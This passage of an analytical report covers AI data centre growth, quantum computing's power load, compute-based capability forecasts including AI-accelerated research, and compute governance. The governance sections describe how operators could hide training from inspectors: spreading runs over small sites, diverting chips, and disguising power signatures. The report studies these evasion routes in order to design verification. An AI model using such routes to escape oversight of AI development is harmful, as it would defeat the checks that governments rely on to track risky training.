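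Financing looks less restrictive than chips today, but it could tighten much faster. A loss of investor confidence could stop many projects within months, while a shortage of turbines or chips slows growth gradually. All six records in the power fit come from a period when money was plentiful, so the fit can't be used to predict growth when money is scarce.

### Local and state resistance

American opinion has turned against data centres. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Pew Research Center survey last summer, 54% said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Satariano and colleagues report protests over electricity prices, water and the environment, and describe data centres as a major issue in the November midterm elections. Officials have already delayed some projects.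 In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on an Amazon data centre because of unanswered questions.

Most large projects have gone ahead despite this. In mid-November, AIAIAI.FYI's map showed 76 large AI sites in operation, 20 under construction and only eight projects that opponents had contested, blocked or cancelled. The eight come from a hand-checked list that is probably incomplete, and nobody can count the projects that companies dropped before announcing them. Still, opposition would have to be much more effective to change the trend before 2028, because the sites due by then are already under construction.

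A project refused by one town usually moves to another, but a state-wide pause on approvals would be harder to avoid. It would matter most in Texas, which has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's survey, more than any other state. Companies could respond by building abroad. According to Uptime Intelligence, North America's share of newly proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. That may reflect opposition at home, but several very large announcements in Europe, the Middle East and Africa could explain it equally well.

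### Linking several sites

Grid connections and local permission limit how large one site can become. A company can avoid part of this problem by training one model across several sites, each with its own power supply. Four 600 MW sites would have a combined capacity of 2,400 MW, more than the largest single site planned for 2028, but each local grid would have to supply at most 600 MW.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin together have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site except Colossus 2. The world's five largest sites together have 4.85 million, 3.3 times as many as Colossus 2. Linking all five would therefore give the same increase as one year of growth at the historical rate. This is only an illustration, because five different companies own the sites and their chips differ.

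The sites need very fast connections to keep their copies of the model consistent. If each site trains on different data and then sends the others its changes to the model, one full set of changes for a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send at 1 terabit per second. Distance adds much less delay, since light crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds. If the link is too slow for an exchange after every training step, the sites can exchange changes less often, but each then works for longer with a slightly outdated model.

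EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that training a leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. The largest site planned for 2028 would have little more than half that much IT power. Training across several campuses may become more attractive as training runs grow. Epoch AI says this is uncommon, but that developers have demonstrated it at a smaller scale than the largest current models.

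If companies link their sites, the size of the largest single site will no longer indicate how large a training run can be. Growth in the largest site's power could then slow to 1.5 times a year while the computing available for one model kept growing much faster. Linking sites would help only with limits that apply to one place, because it would not increase the number of chips or the money available. The largest site's size can also overstate the size of training runs, because its owner may divide it among many users and never train one model on all of it.

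### How much power quantum computers would add

Quantum computers will probably add little to this demand, but the amount depends on how many machines companies build and how much power each one needs. Estimates for error-corrected machines range from about 0.1 MW for the million-qubit spin design to 125 MW for RAND's 20-million-qubit machine. At RAND's power per qubit, a million-qubit machine would need 6.25 MW. Nobody knows how many machines companies will build, so the table shows the total load for three possible numbers.

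| Machines built | At 0.1 MW each | At 6.25 MW each | At 125 MW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 MW | 63 MW | 1,250 MW |
| 100 | 10 MW | 625 MW | 12,500 MW |
| 1,000 | 100 MW | 6,250 MW | 125,000 MW |

AI data centres worldwide had about 29.6 GW of power capacity in late 2025, according to the Stanford AI Index, which Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* summarises. Ten of the smallest quantum computers would add about 0.003% to that total, and a hundred 6.25 MW machines about 2%. Ten of the largest would add 4%, which is roughly the IT power of one Colossus 2.

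AI's power demand will be much larger by the time useful quantum computers exist. EPRI and Epoch AI expect AI power capacity in the United States to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030, an average of about 25 MW a day. At that rate, less than four weeks of growth would equal the load of a hundred quantum computers drawing 6.25 MW each. Reaching 1% of the 50 GW would take 5,000 of the smallest machines, 80 of the middle size or four of the largest.

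The 125 GW in the bottom right corner of the table would exceed the projected capacity of all American AI data centres in 2030. Reaching it with this design is close to impossible, because a thousand such machines would need about 4.8 million refrigerators, and Oak Ridge's researchers expect helium-3 production to support only a small number of large superconducting machines a year. Companies would also have little reason to build so many machines of a design that newer algorithms have already made obsolete.

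High total power use is more plausible if quantum computers become cheap and useful enough for thousands of companies to want one. At 6.25 MW each, a thousand machines would draw about as much power as five sites the size of Colossus 2. That load would still be easier to supply than five AI campuses, because the machines could be spread out so that no local grid had to provide a gigawatt.

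## Capability forecasts built on data centre growth

A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a 90-day training run, roughly seven times the largest published estimate of the training compute for any AI model. It is much harder to predict how much of that capacity a developer will use to train one model, or how capable the model will be. Forecasters who accept the same data centre figures therefore still disagree about whether AI progress will continue at its present pace, speed up or slow down.

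### From chips to training FLOP

A capability forecast that starts from buildings has five steps:

1. Estimate the combined peak speed of the chips at the site.
2. Decide what share of the chips works on one training run, and for how long.
3. Estimate the *utilisation*, which here means the fraction of their peak speed that the chips deliver on average. Chips lose time waiting for data, exchanging results and recovering from faults.
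4. Multiply these together to get the total FLOP.
5. Use past models to convert the total into an expected benchmark score.

The first four steps amount to one formula:

FLOP = H100-equivalents × speed of one H100 × share × utilisation × seconds.

H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit arithmetic, but 16-bit arithmetic is the better basis for comparisons with earlier models. An H100 runs half as fast in that format, at about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The calculation for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the size that Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach in July 2026, is then:

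- Peak speed: 1.1 million × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.09 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.
- Average speed at 40% utilisation: about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
- Total over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds: about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 is a 2025 SpaceXAI model. Colossus 2 has grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents since July, which raises the 90-day total to about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or nine times the compute used to train Grok 4.

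The formula gives sensible results for earlier models. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. With the same run length and utilisation, that gives 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. These are only rough checks, because outside estimates of training compute often use the same information about chips and dates.

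### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Starting value | Alternative | Total (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site | 100% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Share of the site | 100% | 10% | 0.34 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 5% | 0.42 |
| Run length | 90 days | 165 days | 6.2 |
| Run length | 90 days | 270 days | 10 |
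| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 6.8 |
| Computing capacity | 1.1 million | 0.85 to 1.43 million | 2.6 to 4.4 |

The satellite estimate of the site's size is the smallest source of error. Epoch AI expects the true capacity of a record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time. The share of the site used for a run matters most, since it could easily be a tenth of the starting value. A run on a tenth of the site at 15% utilisation would total 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a 270-day run on the whole site in 8-bit arithmetic would total 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 160 times as much.

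A single developer rarely uses all of a large site for one model. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. Each developer also divides its chips between research and *inference*, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

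Most research computing doesn't go into released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

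These percentages are averages over a year, so a developer could still devote a whole site to one run for three months. They help estimate how much training a company can do in total. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than Colossus 2 has now. If half of them were used for research, and 10% of that half for final runs, an average of 87,000 would be training released models. They would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP over a year at 40% utilisation. That is a third of what one 90-day run would use at the site in the worked example, and OpenAI would have to divide it among all the models it released that year.

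Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, so 40% is possible on better hardware. Utilisation is much lower in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Generating those attempts uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% here in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If the chips spent half their time on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the average would fall from 40% to 25% and the 90-day total to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

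**Run length.** Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects this growth to end around May 2027, at about nine months. A longer run performs more FLOP, but it has to start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. Suppose that technology improves at a rate g and that a model must be ready by a fixed date. The value of a run that lasts T years is then proportional to

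T × e^(−gT),

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much performance for the same price. Together these give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved twice as fast, by a factor of nine a year, the best length would be less than five months.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double the total, but developers don't always use it for training. MiniMax-M2 was the only Chinese model in Denain and Wu's sample trained this way.

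These assumptions also explain how training runs could grow faster than the sites that host them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year. Multiplying 3.3 by the 1.4-fold annual growth in run length gives 4.6, close to five, although the rates cover different periods. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need faster-growing sites, links between sites or a larger share of each site to maintain fivefold growth.

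### Missing training figures

The last step of the chain, from FLOP to a benchmark score, requires data on the training compute of past models, which leading developers no longer publish. Outsiders have to estimate it from remarks about cost. Epoch AI used comments from Anthropic suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate its training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. It labels its estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

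Even researchers with inside access may not learn how a company divides its chips. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. Globaia reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits computing between capabilities and safety.

### What a FLOP buys

Better training methods allow a model to reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run two years from now would match one nine times larger today. Epoch AI gives a range of two to six for the yearly factor, so the two-year gain could be from 4 to 36 times. This uncertainty would remain even if forecasters knew exactly how many chips a future site would have.

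Progress on benchmarks also sped up when training methods changed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year both before and after the change, so it can't explain the faster progress.

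The models with the most training compute are often not the best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that SpaceXAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that SpaceXAI's competitors had found. Those competitors run many experiments before a long training run, so compute that isn't used to train the final model still contributes to its quality.

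A high benchmark score is also an imperfect guide to how well a model does useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. None of them met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the previous one. GPT-5 broke this pattern. It was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but very likely used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

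The explanation is *post-training*, the stages after pre-training that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Most language models had used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, but in late 2024 researchers found ways to make additional post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind of post-training. This would cut the total cost by about a factor of nine.

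OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the computing power for experiments and the high-quality training tasks, and had reason not to wait because of competition, especially from Anthropic in coding. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

A forecast that assumed a capable new model must use more FLOP than its predecessor would have been wrong about GPT-5. But OpenAI's spending on research computing probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and much of this paid for the experiments behind the new methods. The total computing available for research may therefore be a better guide to capability than the size of the largest run.

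Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be a temporary exception to the rise in training compute. By one estimate, developers were increasing reinforcement learning tenfold every few months, which adds little to total compute only while reinforcement learning is a small part of training. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but without a published figure for its training compute, outsiders can't check the prediction directly.

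### From compute growth to longer tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses total research computing to forecast METR's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people need for the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their argument has three parts. The time horizon depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing. If both the time horizon and research computing have grown at steady rates, then

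growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research computing,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing would eventually halve the growth rate of the time horizon, so it would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same training methods but different amounts of computing. If the theory is right, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with computing on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model balanced its size against its training data. But the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard two families as decisive.

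OpenAI's own spending projections imply that growth in computing power will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, the formula predicts that models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

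The most disputable assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model is that computing alone limits the search for better algorithms. If AI systems can do much of the research themselves, progress could speed up without faster growth in computing. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model would fail in that case.

### Three forecasts

In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI judged that the growth in training compute, power and spending appeared set to continue until 2030. GPT-6 Astra had the best ECI score in September 2026, at 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Another two years at 14 points a year would bring the best score to 194. No fixed point on the index corresponds to human-level work, so this projection describes how fast models would improve more than what they would be able to do.

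The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects progress to accelerate as AI systems take over more AI research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, its researchers Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. Over two years, a four-month doubling time would make the tasks AI systems can complete 64 times as long, compared with 11 times for a seven-month doubling time.

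METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence for this view so far. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the company's version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. With great uncertainty, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

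This conflicts with the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress can't double in speed unless computing also grows faster. However, the study covers only one company, the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal by saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

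The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic's previous estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Epoch AI's index of released models from all companies still shows steady growth. The higher figure and the steady index can both be correct, since one company can speed up before it releases its newest models.

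In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the measured acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He suggests, by simple extrapolation, that full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, could be less than a year away. That requires the trend to continue through tasks that AI can't yet do alone. According to McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training unaided.

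In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because each further increase in computing costs much more than the last. According to Epoch AI, training costs are rising 3.5-fold each year, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million. At that rate, a leading training run would cost about $21 billion in mid-2028 and $260 billion in mid-2030. The 2030 cost is over 40% of the four largest cloud and internet companies' expected investment in 2026.

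Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs are growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company spending $40 billion a year could pay for a $21 billion run, but would have much less left for experiments and serving users. Ord's argument is therefore stronger for 2029 and 2030 than for 2027, unless investors lose confidence earlier.

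### If construction stalled

A halt to construction would take time to affect the largest training runs. Colossus 2, at its November 2026 size, could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 270 days, or 27 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, it would reach that level around mid-2027. Linking several sites would postpone the limit further.

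After that, the forecasts diverge. Epoch AI's trend of continued scaling depends on new sites and would end without them. Operators could still replace old chips with new ones in the same buildings, which would increase computing by roughly 40% a year at constant power. Whitfill and colleagues use data in which the time horizon and research computing have grown at nearly the same rate. In their model, if computing grew 40% a year, the time horizon would double about every two years instead of every seven months.

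On the AI Futures view, the slowdown would be milder, because AI researchers could keep improving algorithms on existing chips. An extension of the model by Whitfill and colleagues shows what the disagreement is about. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to

(1 − α) × growth of experimental computing + α × growth of research labour,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with computing. If α is close to 0, better AI researchers achieve little without more chips for their experiments. If it is close to 1, a growing workforce of AI researchers could sustain progress even with a fixed number of chips. METR's findings suggest that α is well above 0. They can't show how progress would continue without new chips, because Anthropic's computing was growing quickly during the period METR studied.

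Ord already expects a slowdown, and on his view a stall would make it earlier and sharper. If companies stopped building because of the cost, they would probably also cut experiments, and progress would depend more on cheaper chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so a fixed budget would still buy more computing, but far less than a fivefold increase.

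### Whether quantum hardware belongs in the forecasts

These calculations do not include quantum hardware. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips, longer runs and better AI processors. Whitfill and colleagues use training compute, experimental compute and algorithms as inputs, and add research labour in an extension. The arguments about acceleration and cost concern AI researchers and the price of ordinary chips. Leaving out quantum computers is reasonable for now, because slow logical operations and the overhead of loading data make them unsuited to the matrix multiplications in AI training.

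A quantum speedup would have to be large to change a forecast. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a 10% increase in effective compute would bring a given level of effective compute forward by three weeks, much less than the usual error in predicting when a data centre will open. Doubling effective compute would bring it forward by about five months, enough to justify a separate term in the model.

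An error-corrected quantum computer would justify adding quantum hardware to a capability forecast if it performed a substantial part of a real training run faster than AI chips of equal cost. The test would have to include the time for loading data and reading out results, and the advantage would have to persist as the model grew. So would a model trained on data from a quantum computer, if it reached a given benchmark score with half the usual FLOP. That model would have to be compared with one trained on the best data that classical computers could produce for the same money. If the gain appeared only in chemistry, it would belong in a forecast of AI for chemistry, not a forecast of general capability.

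## Policy studies: detecting large computing sites and setting limits by computing power

Training a leading AI model takes so many chips that a developer can hardly do it in secret, which gives governments a way to set and enforce rules. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that outsiders can find most AI data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, but that smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings. Some designs for a code-breaking quantum computer would draw more power than that, and others less.

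### Why governments look at computing power

The main argument for compute governance comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and a government can't easily recall the copies. Chips are physical objects, so anyone who wants more computing power has to obtain more of them or rent them from an owner. The paper names four properties that make computing power easier to govern:

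- **Detectability:** large training runs need thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- **Excludability:** a government can stop someone from obtaining or using chips.
- **Quantifiability:** regulators can count chips and operations, and put the numbers in a rule.
- **Concentrated supply:** a few companies control the most difficult steps in making AI chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how a few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Governments that can inspect these companies can follow nearly every new AI chip from the factory to its buyer.

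Sastry and colleagues suggest several uses for this control. An international register of AI chips would show who could train a large model. Physical limits on the connections between chips would stop owners from combining them into bigger clusters. A risky training run might need approval from several parties. The 19 co-authors disagree about which of these measures are desirable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists computing power among the most promising ways to check what AI developers do.

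A site that regulators can easily find is also easy to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Owners may therefore want to hide a site to protect it from attack, even if they are not trying to evade AI rules.

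### The smallest site that outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: making sure that monitored sites follow the rules, bringing all new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first task to fail as the permitted amount of computing fell, because smaller sites have fewer distinctive features.

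Cooling equipment is the most useful of these features to look for in satellite images. The table shows how it varies with site size. The last column applies the formula for training compute, assuming a 90-day run, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Possible training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
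| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 3.1 × 10²³ |

A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore suspicious. But 3% of a million buildings is 30,000, so searchers would also need other evidence.

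The 10 MW limit comes from one test of Joshua Clymer's 2025 program for classifying satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more thorough search, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws a high, steady load, and so do some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about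 as much power as the smallest of these data centres.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate that much, so a state might be able to power such a site without using the grid, though it would still have to get rid of the heat.

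### Counting the missing chips

Counting chips is another way to check for hidden clusters. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If so, a hidden cluster could have at most two-thirds of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and it would probably be smaller because the missing chips are likely to have many owners.

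Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing capacity and about 3% of H100-equivalents sold worldwide.

The AI Futures Project expects a smaller share to escape detection if the United States and China cooperate. Its scenario *Plan A* describes an agreement in which both countries control the supply of new chips and inspect each other's data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives the group's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could obtain between 0.1%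 and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement.

Even this small share could train a large model. At the end of 2025, 1.4% of the world total was about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 8.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. A 0.1% share could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the monitored sites would have far more computing power. But the group's members had different intuitions about hidden projects, and it still reports "substantial uncertainty" about them.

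### Checking what a known site is doing

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes finding out with a power meter that the operator doesn't control. During a training run, the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second. Answering users' requests produces no such rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

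Overheated chips or congested network links can make the rhythm speed up or slow down, so the method looks for a frequency that drifts gradually. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings when the operator did not try to hide them and the meter took at least two readings a second. It raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without a large training run.

At that rate, an inspector who tested every five-minute recording separately would get about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Combining a full day's recordings works better. This caught at least 87% of runs, even against the most effective of eight ways of hiding, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Testing all 99 sites in Epoch AI's survey every day at that rate would produce about 36 false alarms a year, few enough for inspectors to follow up.

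These error rates may be too optimistic for real data centres. The simulated training run had 90% of the peak power of the AI workload, so the results are weak evidence for a site where training takes a tenth of the power. They also depend on the power supplies passing the signal to the meter unchanged. Operators already have a good reason to smooth these power swings, which can disturb the grid. The meter detects a regular schedule, so another program with the same schedule would also trigger it.

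Sensors closer to the chips can collect more detail, but they require more access. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a probe on a GPU's power cable distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In another study, sensors on the chips recognised training 98.2% of the time, but only 43% to 87% of the time when the operator disguised the most difficult workloads.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, therefore recommends several independent kinds of evidence. Security features in the chips could record what the chips compute. Separate devices could copy the data that passes between chips, or measure the chips' power use. Whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff could reveal violations that the equipment misses. Satellite images would only supplement these methods.

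The power measurements would help inspectors check whether an operator has declared all its computing. The operator declares its training runs, and inspectors repeat parts of them on a trusted computer to check that the declarations are accurate. They then compare the declared total with what the site could have computed. For example, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If the declared runs add up to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the computing is undeclared.

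If a fifth of the expected computation is missing, the cause could be a secret training run or chips running at 32% utilisation instead of 40%. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's normal utilisation and power use as an unsolved problem. Much of the other equipment has yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

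### Objections and replies

Developers could avoid detection by spreading a training run across many small sites. Ten 1 MW sites can hold as many chips as one 10 MW site, and each small site looks like an ordinary building. Slow connections limit this, because the sites have to exchange model updates during training. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that better methods for training over slow connections will make enforcement harder. Tracking chips from the factory would help because it works wherever the owner installs them, but it would miss chips hidden before tracking began.

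More efficient chips also weaken detection, because the amount of computing that fits under the 10 MW power limit keeps growing. At about 360 watts per H100-equivalent, Supermicro's cooling figure for a Vera Rubin rack, a 10 MW site could hold about 28,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Better algorithms add to the problem by reducing the FLOP needed for a given level of performance.

Sastry and colleagues accept that this progress limits compute governance, and suggest that regulators review their controls regularly. Lower limits would keep dangerous models under the rules, but would also cover more developers and smaller sites, which are harder to find. The AI Futures Project treats an agreement as temporary. According to *Introducing Plan A*, such an agreement would become impossible once ordinary academic computers could train a dangerous model, so the parties should use the time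 before then to make AI safe.

Many sites also mix training with other work, often for several customers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because rental agreements are sometimes secret. A power meter for the whole site is least useful at these mixed-use sites, where inspectors would need reports from the cloud company or devices that observe separate groups of chips.

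Closer inspection could expose private data, trade secrets and the models themselves. It could also give a government or an international body too much power over who may build AI. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exclude small-scale computing and use methods that reveal as little as possible. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to thousands of chips running for months. They suggest that both sides vet the monitoring devices and several parties approve any enforcement action. These safeguards protect most computer users, but companies would have to trust largely unproven equipment.

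Data centres are easier to inspect than some other AI hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

### Laws that count training FLOP

Several laws already use the amount of training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, but they can't run most tests of a model's abilities until the model exists.

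- **European Union:** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents.
- **California:** The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
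- **New York:** The RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It takes effect in January 2027.

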